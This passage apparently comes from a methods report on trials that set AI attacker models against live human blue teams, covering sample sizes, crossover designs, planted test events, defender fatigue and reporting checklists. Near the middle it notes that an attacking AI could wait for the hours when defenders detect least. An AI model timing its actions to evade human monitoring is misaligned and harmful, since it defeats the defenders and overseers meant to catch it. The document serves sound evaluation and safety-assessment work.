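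The formula assumes independent runs, but the outcomes of runs against the same team are correlated because a better team catches more of the runs it faces. If the correlation within a team is ρ and each team faces m runs, the total number of runs must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six runs per team and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5 and the requirement rises to 207 runs per group.

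| Runs per team | Runs per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 138 |
| 3 | 166 | 56 |
| 6 | 207 | 35 |
| 12 | 290 | 25 |
| 24 | 456 | 19 |

Each extra run against the same teams helps less than the one before. At this correlation, each group needs at least 14 teams, however many runs there are. The six-run design in the table needs 70 teams in all, or 700 people if each team has ten members. By comparison, the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and Locked Shields had 19 blue teams in 2017.

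Letting every team face both models reduces the cost, because differences between teams then cancel out. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, give the factor for this design as

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη

where m is now the number of runs per team in each period, and η is the correlation between runs that meet the same team in different periods. Suppose each team faces three runs by each model. If η is 0.08, the factor is 0.96 and about 45 teams are enough instead of 70. (A correction for small samples adds about two teams to either figure.) Nineteen teams could reliably detect only a gap of about 23 points.

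The saving depends heavily on η, which nobody seems to have measured for blue teams. In Arnup and colleagues' example of deaths in intensive care, lowering η from 0.007 to 0.006 raised the number of units needed from 22 to 27. *Communicating benign biopsy results by telephone in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, a trial protocol that also lacked an estimate of η, cautiously set it to zero. Setting η to zero here would raise the number of teams needed from 45 to 56.

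Using the same defenders in both periods is the most statistically efficient choice, according to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, because it removes differences between people as well as between groups. It also lets the defenders remember the most about the attacker.

Mistakes in these calculations are common even in medicine. Arnup and colleagues cite a review of crossover trials in which only 10% of the sample-size calculations handled both the grouping and the crossover properly, and 34% assumed that all observations were independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that AI researchers make a similar error with benchmarks. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the true margin of error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. An attack trial with 200 runs against eight teams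 has the same problem, so it should report the number of teams along with the number of runs.

The number of random assignments also matters. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that alternating treatments can yield many observations from few independent assignments. If the organisers toss a coin each morning to decide which model attacks that day, a five-day exercise contains five assignments, no matter how many runs it has.

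*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% rather than 5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number of independent runs needed per group from 138 to 235. It also notes that testing an interaction takes about four times as many participants as testing a main effect. Few cyber trials will be large enough to test an interaction such as whether defender fatigue helps model B more than model A.

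### Harmless test events

Attack runs are too few to show how alertness changes from hour to hour, so organisers could plant harmless test events, such as a login made to look stolen, and record whether defenders report them. Airports test screeners in the same way with artificial threat images. Test events need far fewer resources than attack runs. Detecting a fall in the reporting rate from 80% to 65% between the two halves of a shift would still take about 138 events in each half, but 20 teams could supply these if each team received seven in each half. The results can be pooled because comparing each team with itself removes most of the differences between teams.

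Test events have the drawback of making signals less rare. Suppose a team inspects 500 alerts in a shift, two of which come from a real attack run. Adding eight test events raises the share of signals from 0.4% to 2%. An observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 who weighs misses and false alarms equally and uses the best criterion would then catch about 38% of signals instead of 17%. The change in real analysts would probably be smaller, but it could still be as large as the decline the test events are meant to measure. The eight events also take 80 to 160 minutes to investigate, at 10 to 20 minutes each.

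Test events can raise the detection rate. If every model and every block of hours gets the same rate of test events, the increase should be similar for all of them and leave the comparison mostly intact, but the absolute detection rate will still be too high. The organisers can find out by how much if they leave test events out for a random selection of teams.

An attack run changes how defenders respond to test events, by distracting them or putting them on guard. Adjusting a model's score for alertness measured during its own run would therefore remove part of the model's effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises collecting baseline data before randomisation. The equivalent here is to measure alertness before the random draw that decides which model attacks next.

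The events should also differ from the attackers' usual first steps, or they will train defenders to catch the real runs. Researchers can also use ordinary logs to detect changes in behaviour without side effects, by measuring how long an alert waits before someone opens it, how long investigations take and what share of harmless alerts defenders escalate. These measures are weaker because they don't show whether defenders would have caught an attack.

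### Rested defenders or all hours

Organisers can avoid much of the effect of fatigue by attacking only rested teams, for example in the first two hours of a day shift after a full night's sleep. Differences between models are then easier to see, and another laboratory can reproduce the conditions. However, the trial takes more days. A team that can take one two-hour run a day needs six days for six runs, while a team tested throughout an eight-hour shift needs a day and a half.

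Trials with rested teams show which model is harder to catch under fixed conditions, but not how often a model would get through in ordinary use of the network. With the invented detection rates of 80% in the first half of the shift and 65% in the second, rested defenders miss 20% of runs. If attacks come equally often in both halves, 27.5% escape. An attacker who knows the rota and always strikes late succeeds 35% of the time. An AI system loses almost nothing by waiting for the hour when defenders detect least, so a safety assessment that reports only the 20% figure would understate the risk.

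A comparison of two models can reasonably use rested defenders, as long as nobody presents the result as an everyday detection rate. Sampling all hours in blocks is better for estimating risk. It produces a separate rate for each block, so a reader can reweight the results for a company with no night shift or an attacker who strikes only at 04:00. However, each block's rate will be based on few runs and needs a wide margin of error.

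### What a trial report should state

Existing guidance on AI evaluations only partly covers how people change during a trial. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. It covers the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and how the evaluators recruited people for any human comparison and elicited their performance. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, but think extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly simple. Its summary checklist doesn't include the hour of the test or how long people had been working. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists practice, but not fatigue, among the threats to a causal conclusion, and recommends checks for learning and task order.

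Developers do not consistently report even the simpler details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with the STREAM standard and found several recommended details missing from all of them. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that published model documentation often omits whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

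A trial with live defenders should report at least the following.

| Item | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings for every run | Whether the attacker changed while the defenders were tiring |
| Start and end of each run by the clock, with any pauses | Whether the models attacked at comparable hours |
| Defenders' shift start, breaks and last sleep | Whether time on task, time of day and hours awake can be separated |
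| Position of each run in the team's sequence, and earlier contact with the same model | Practice and carryover |
| Handovers and number of people on duty during each run | Lost information and thin staffing |
| Preparation time and what the defenders knew about the schedule | How far the result applies to an unannounced attack |
| How chance decided the order, the start times and the teams | Whether the organisers' choices could have favoured a model |
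| Why each run ended, and when defenders detected it | Correct treatment of undetected runs |
| Number, timing and detection rate of test events | Alertness, and how far the events raised signal probability |
| Number of teams as well as runs, and results for each block of hours | Whether the margin of error is realistic |

Preparation time can decide the outcome. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the 30-minute head start critical to their AI defender's success on the military network, because the defender had set its firewall rules before the attacker's first scans.

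Researchers do not always list results by time period, such as by block of hours. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* found that only six of ten published analyses of stepped wedge trials, a design in which time is a known confounder, showed how the outcome changed over time.

Security justifies withholding some details, such as the weaknesses an attacker exploited. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive material to an independent body and publishing that body's statement. Start times, shift lengths and run order rarely need such protection. A public file with one row per run would let other researchers redo the analysis.
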